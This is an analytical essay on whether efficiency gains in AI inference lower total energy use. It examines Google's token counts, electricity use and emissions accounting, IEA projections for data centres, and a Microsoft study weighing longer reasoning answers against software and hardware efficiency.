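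The claim that demand for reasoning is virtually unbounded is stronger than necessary for the argument. Wiesner and colleagues say that performance keeps improving with exponential increases in computation, so each further step takes several times as much computation as the last. Suppose a user values an answer at *A* times the natural logarithm of its length in tokens, and pays *p* per token. The best length is *A ÷ p*. If *A* is 2 cents and a million tokens cost $10, the user wants 2,000 tokens and pays 2 cents. If the price falls to $1, the user wants 20,000 tokens and still pays 2 cents.

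Under these assumptions, the elasticity of an answer's length is exactly 1. If energy per token falls along with the price, longer reasoning uses up the whole saving, and any increase in the number of requests raises total energy. This can happen even if demand is limited. But the result holds only while longer reasoning continues to help and the answer is not yet good enough.

For some tasks, people seem to have reached that point already. In Demirer and colleagues' data, customers used much less capable models for translation than for programming. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model loses half its share of programming within about nine weeks as better ones arrive, compared with seven months for role-play. Its share of translation didn't decline. Efficiency gains in translation are therefore more likely to reduce energy use. But programming accounts for half of the use that OpenRouter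 classifies, and programming customers keep moving to better models.

Demirer and colleagues' doubts about a Jevons paradox don't contradict this argument, because they studied how customers responded to small price differences over short periods. Wiesner and colleagues are concerned with how developers and customers will respond to much larger gains over several years, for which nobody has a good estimate of elasticity. A better test would randomly vary prices between groups of customers for a year or more and record everything they bought, including from rival companies, and the energy used to provide it.

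Wiesner and colleagues recommend limits on data centres' total energy use or taxes on their environmental damage. A limit would work however strongly demand responds to price, provided that governments enforced it. A tax would keep prices from falling as far, but its effect could be small. If electricity makes up 20% of the cost of a request, a tax that doubled the price of electricity would raise that cost by only 20%, which is little compared with recent price falls.

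## What has happened to total energy use

Google's published figures allow a rough comparison of its savings per use with its growth. In *I/O 2026*, its chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported that the company processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, about 480 trillion in May 2025 and over 3,200 trillion in May 2026. According to Axios, Google's electricity use grew by 27% in 2024 and 37% in 2025, or about 74% over the two years.

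### Google's tokens and electricity

Between May 2024 and May 2025, the number of tokens Google processed rose 49-fold, while the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold. If the energy used per token had also fallen 33-fold, Google's total energy use for processing tokens would have been about 1.5 times its earlier level (49 ÷ 33).

This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines a count of tokens with a saving per prompt. It assumes that the average prompt used as many tokens in 2025 as in 2024, but the average was probably higher in 2025. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* cites an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model that can reason before it answers, used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the previous version. If that were true of all requests, a 49-fold increase in tokens would mean only 2.9 times as many requests,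 and total energy use would have fallen by 91% instead of rising by half.

The two figures also cover different products. The token count includes AI features in Search and models that other companies use through Google's programming interface, while the energy figure covers only text prompts in the Gemini app. In May 2026, the programming interface handled roughly 19 billion tokens a minute, or over 800 trillion a month, which was about a quarter of the total token count.

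Tokens may also account for a small part of Google's electricity. Later in 2025, the company reached 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. At 0.312 joules each, the figure given earlier for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reasoning at length, they would use about 1.4 terawatt-hours a year, or 3% of the 43.6 terawatt-hours Google used in 2025. Google's own models could easily use several times as much per token, and the Qwen figure covers only the GPU, not cooling or anything else. Even so, much of Google's electricity probably goes to other work, such as training, video, ordinary search and the computing it rents to customers.

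The growth rates are also evidence that the company's electricity use did not mostly follow its token count. Token growth slowed from 49-fold in the year to May 2025 to about 7-fold in the year after, while growth in electricity use rose from 27% to 37%, though the periods for tokens and electricity don't match exactly.

Google's energy figure stops at May 2025, so the rough comparison does too. Pichai reported that daily requests to the Gemini app grew more than sevenfold in the following year, while monthly users rose from 400 million to over 900 million. To keep the app's total energy use flat, energy per request would have had to fall more than sevenfold. Google's newest chips do up to twice as much work per watt, so even if they had handled every request, software would still have had to cut energy per request more than 3.5-fold.

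### Emissions in 2025

Google's emissions rose by 16% or 18% in 2025, depending on which of the company's two published totals one uses. Axios reports the 18% rise, while *Google, Amazon emissions rise sharply, driven by AI boom* (Holmberg, 2026) reports the 16% rise and a total of 18.8 million tonnes.

The larger total follows the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* lists its parts for Alphabet, Google's parent company:

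| Source of emissions, 2025 | Million tonnes |
|---|---|
| Fuel and refrigerant leaks (scope 1) | 0.09 |
| Purchased electricity and heat, market-based (scope 2) | 2.82 |
| Capital goods such as servers and buildings, plus customers' use of Google devices | 8.98 |
| Other purchased goods and services | 4.02 |
| Transport and distribution | 1.07 |
| Other indirect emissions, such as travel and fuel supply | 1.87 |
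| Total | 18.85 |

The last four sources make up scope 3, the indirect emissions other than those from purchased energy. For confidentiality, Alphabet combines emissions from capital goods with those from the use of its devices, but the devices are a minor part.

Google tracks its climate goals with a smaller, "ambition-based" emissions total. According to ESG Dive, this total leaves out some food and other purchases that Google considers peripheral, and subtracts certificates for clean electricity in the supply chain and for sustainable aviation fuel. It was about 14.5 million tonnes in 2025 and is the total that rose by 18%.

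Emissions growth from hardware and construction outweighed the savings in Google's operations. In 2025, operational emissions (scopes 1 and 2) fell by 2% and supply-chain emissions grew by 25%, according to *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, 2026). The fall was about 0.06 million tonnes, from roughly 3 million, while the increase was about 2.3 million tonnes on the ambition-based count, nearly 40 times as much. Google attributes the increase to the scale of new AI infrastructure and to Asian suppliers that run on grids with little clean power. Computer Weekly reports a similar pattern in 2024, when scope 3 emissions rose by 22% while scopes 1 and 2 fell.

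Manufacturing's share of emissions looks much larger here than it did for a single chip, where embodied emissions were 11% or 24% of the lifetime total. One reason is that the Greenhouse Gas Protocol counts all the emissions from making a server in the year the company buys it, while the chip study compared manufacturing emissions with those from six years of electricity use. A fast-growing company therefore records manufacturing emissions for many machines that have barely started to run. The estimate is also uncertain because only about 7% of the emissions from capital goods were calculated with data from suppliers.

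The 2% fall in operational emissions depends on market-based accounting. Under location-based accounting, Google's emissions from purchased energy were 15.1 million tonnes in 2025, compared with 2.8 million under the market-based method. Google's location-based rate of 345 grams per kWh for 2024 implies about 11 million tonnes that year, so emissions on this basis rose by more than a third, roughly in line with electricity use.

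Market-based figures can also hide most of the benefit of better software:

| Region | Share of Google's electricity | Grams per kWh, location-based | Grams per kWh, market-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 74% | 363 | 24 |
| Asia Pacific | 10% | 501 | 420 |

A programmer who saves a gigawatt-hour in North America cuts Google's location-based emissions by 363 tonnes but its market-based emissions by only 24 tonnes. The same saving in Asia Pacific cuts market-based emissions by 420 tonnes. Asia Pacific accounts for two-thirds of Google's market-based emissions from purchased energy but uses only a tenth of its electricity.

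Software that frees machine time could cut Google's reported emissions more than software that only lowers power use. If servers caused all 9 million tonnes in the capital goods row, buying 10% fewer would save 0.9 million tonnes a year, while using 10% less electricity would save 0.28 million at market-based rates. Servers caused less than the full 9 million, because data centre construction alone caused about 2.3 million tonnes, according to *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*. Freeing machine time also saves these emissions only if Google buys fewer machines as a result, and in 2025 it was buying more.

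### The 58 million tonnes of avoided emissions

Google also reports that more efficient hardware and software and clean-energy purchases "avoided" over 58 million tonnes of emissions in 2025. Its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) defines avoided emissions as the difference between actual emissions and "a scenario where we didn't take action". According to Brandt, the ambition-based footprint would have been five times larger without these measures.

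Avoided emissions are measured against a hypothetical scenario, not the previous year, so a company can report them even when its actual emissions rise. Suppose a service answers 100 requests at 10 grams each in one year and 1,000 requests at 4 grams each in the next. Its emissions rise from 1 kg to 4 kg. If the service had never improved, the second year's emissions would have been 10 kg, so the company can report 6 kg avoided. If requests then double at the same 4 grams each, both actual and avoided emissions double.

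The figure therefore depends on what would have happened otherwise. Trellis' *Google’s AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* (2026) reports that the comparison includes efficiency investments going back to 2018. Google's definition also covers actions taken "as part of normal operations", so the total can include improvements that any large operator would have made to save money.

Clean-energy purchases explain 12.3 million tonnes of the difference in emissions between the imagined Google and the real one. That is the gap between Google's location-based and market-based figures for purchased energy. If the other 46 million tonnes came entirely from electricity at Google's location-based rate, the company would have used roughly another 131 terawatt-hours, or about 175 in total, which is more than a third of what all the world's data centres used that year. Some of the 46 million tonnes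 may instead come from hardware that Google didn't have to buy. Either way, the company would have needed several times as many resources to provide the same services, so it would almost certainly have provided fewer.

The 58 million tonnes is best read as an estimate of the extra emissions from producing the same output with older technology and no clean-energy contracts. It doesn't establish how much Google's efficiency work has reduced global emissions.

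### From flat to fast growth

Efficiency gains once kept the world's data centre energy use nearly flat, even as computing grew 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018. Masanet and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates*, estimated that data centres used 194 terawatt-hours in 2010 and 205 in 2018. Computing grew by about 26% a year, while the energy needed for each unit of it fell by about 20% a year.

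Some of those gains can't happen again, because companies have already moved much of their work from small, badly cooled server rooms to large data centres, and already use software to run many jobs on one machine instead of leaving separate machines mostly idle.

The flat period ended before the current AI boom. Rottenberg and colleagues cite International Energy Agency (IEA) figures showing that data centre electricity use has grown by about 12% a year since 2017, five years before ChatGPT appeared. They attribute the growth to cloud computing, online video and social media as well as AI. The IEA had trouble separating AI's share, partly because companies publish little about how their machines are used.

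Growth has since accelerated. Data centre electricity demand rose by 17% in 2025, while total electricity demand rose by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. That increase brings data centre use from 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to about 486. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that demand from AI-focused data centres rose by 50% because of video generation, reasoning and AI agents. Total use rose even as the energy used per AI task was falling at a rate that the IEA found to be unprecedented in the history of energy.

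The agency's projections for 2030 have changed little:

| Published | Projected use in 2030, terawatt-hours |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 945 |
| 2026, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* | 950 |
| November 2026, under governments' stated policies | about 1,000 |

The middle figure comes from *The IEA Weighs in*, by a reviewer of the 2025 report, and the last from Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Reaching 1,000 terawatt-hours would take growth of about 15% a year from 2025, slightly less than the growth in 2025. The IEA also models cases with faster or slower adoption of AI, different rates of efficiency improvement and shortages of energy infrastructure, so the central figure is uncertain even though it has been stable.

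Emissions should grow more slowly than electricity use because grids are getting cleaner. Rottenberg and colleagues cite the IEA's 2025 projection that data centre emissions will roughly double to 320 million tonnes by 2030, about 1% of the world's CO2 emissions.

### Longer answers against better software

The Microsoft study *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* models how efficiency gains and longer answers might offset each other. The researchers estimated energy per query from a GPU server's power, the answer's length in tokens, how fast the server produces tokens, and the PUE. They drew 10,000 random combinations of answer length, server power and PUE for three open models with over 200 billion parameters, running on busy H100 servers.

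An ordinary query, with a median answer of 300 tokens, used a median of 0.31 watt-hours. When the median answer was 5,000 tokens, as with a reasoning model, the figure was 3.91 watt-hours. The researchers then scaled this up to a billion queries a day, adding 31% for uneven demand, spare machines and networking:

| A billion queries a day | Gigawatt-hours a day |
|---|---|
| All ordinary | 0.73 |
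| All ordinary, with efficiency gains | 0.33 |
| 10% with long answers | 1.7 |
| 10% with long answers, with efficiency gains | 0.8 |

Multiplying the median of 0.31 watt-hours by a billion and adding 31% would give only 0.41 gigawatt-hours for the first row. The study's total is higher because the average query uses more energy than the median one, which is also why Google's median is hard to scale up.

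If a tenth of the answers become long, total energy use more than doubles, and those answers account for about 60% of it. Efficiency gains of 1.5- to 3-fold bring the total back to about its original level. The researchers consider gains of 8- to 20-fold possible if models, serving software and hardware all improve together. They calculate this range by multiplying moderate gains from each of the three. This allows for some overlap between the gains but is still optimistic, because such savings combined poorly in the experiments described earlier.

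The scenario keeps the number of queries and the share of long answers fixed, and the result depends heavily on both. By the study's figures, the total would return to 1.7 gigawatt-hours even with the efficiency gains if long answers rose from 10% to 30% of queries, or if the number of queries slightly more than doubled. The researchers, all Microsoft employees, acknowledge that more efficient queries can lead to more and longer ones, and leave that for future work.

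They also expect that they underestimated the energy needed for very long answers, because they assumed that servers keep producing tokens at the same speed as the context grows. The model doesn't cover images or video, and it handles very long prompts poorly, so its estimates are less reliable for AI agents that read 100,000 tokens at a time.

Text chat uses too little energy to explain the growth in the world total. Without efficiency gains, ten billion queries a day, a tenth of them with long answers, would use about 6 terawatt-hours a year. Google's electricity use rose by nearly twice that in 2025. The researchers expect training, rapid adoption and the concentration of new data centres in a few places to strain grids more than answering queries does.

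They also point out that past forecasts of computing's energy use were often far too high. A 1999 forecast was that the internet could consume half of the US grid's output by 2010, but data centres' share peaked at around 2%. A 2015 forecast put data centres' use at 8,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. These errors are a good reason to doubt extreme forecasts, but a weaker reason to expect the old pattern to return. The study's updated estimate for 2030 is 600 to 800 terawatt-hours, and the IEA's projection is already well above that.

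### What a total can't show

When total energy use rises, efficiency may have saved a great deal of energy, or it may have caused part of the rise. Suppose a company's electricity use goes from 100 to 137 gigawatt-hours in a year when its software becomes twice as efficient, so its output grows 2.74-fold. If customers would have wanted all that output anyway, the old software would have used 274 gigawatt-hours, and efficiency saved half of that. But if output would have grown by only 20% without cheaper computing, the old software would have used 120 gigawatt-hours, and efficiency added 17. The company uses 137 gigawatt-hours in both cases, so distinguishing them requires knowing how demand responds to price.

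The world figures have the same gap. The 12% annual growth in electricity use since 2017 could mean that computing kept growing at 26% a year while efficiency gains slowed by about half. It could also mean that efficiency kept improving as before while computing grew faster, at about 40% a year. The electricity total fits both explanations equally well, though they would need different remedies.

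### When power is scarce

A shortage of power, like the shortage of chips described earlier, can prevent an efficiency gain from reducing electricity use at all. Suppose a data centre has a 100-megawatt grid connection, runs at that limit and has customers waiting. If its programmers halve the energy per response, it can answer twice as many requests while still drawing 100 megawatts. Brandt lists long waits for grid connections among Google's difficulties, and the IEA describes worsening bottlenecks across the industry, so many operators may be in a similar position.

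Better power management can increase a site's electricity use. Operators leave a margin below the site's power limit because servers sometimes all draw a lot of power at once. The Microsoft researchers cite work in which controlling those peaks made room for up to 30% more servers in existing clusters. If a site with a 100-megawatt limit averages 70 megawatts and adds 30% more servers that draw as much as the old ones, its average rises to 91 megawatts. The total rises because the site uses capacity it previously kept in reserve, even if each response takes no more energy than before.

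Over several years, the effect on total energy use depends on how many data centres companies build. A company that gets more output from each megawatt could meet its customers' needs with fewer new data centres, or it could build more because each one is more profitable. So far, spending has risen. Five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected a further 75% increase in 2026. Google planned to spend $180 billion to $190 billion in 2026, about six times as much as in 2022.
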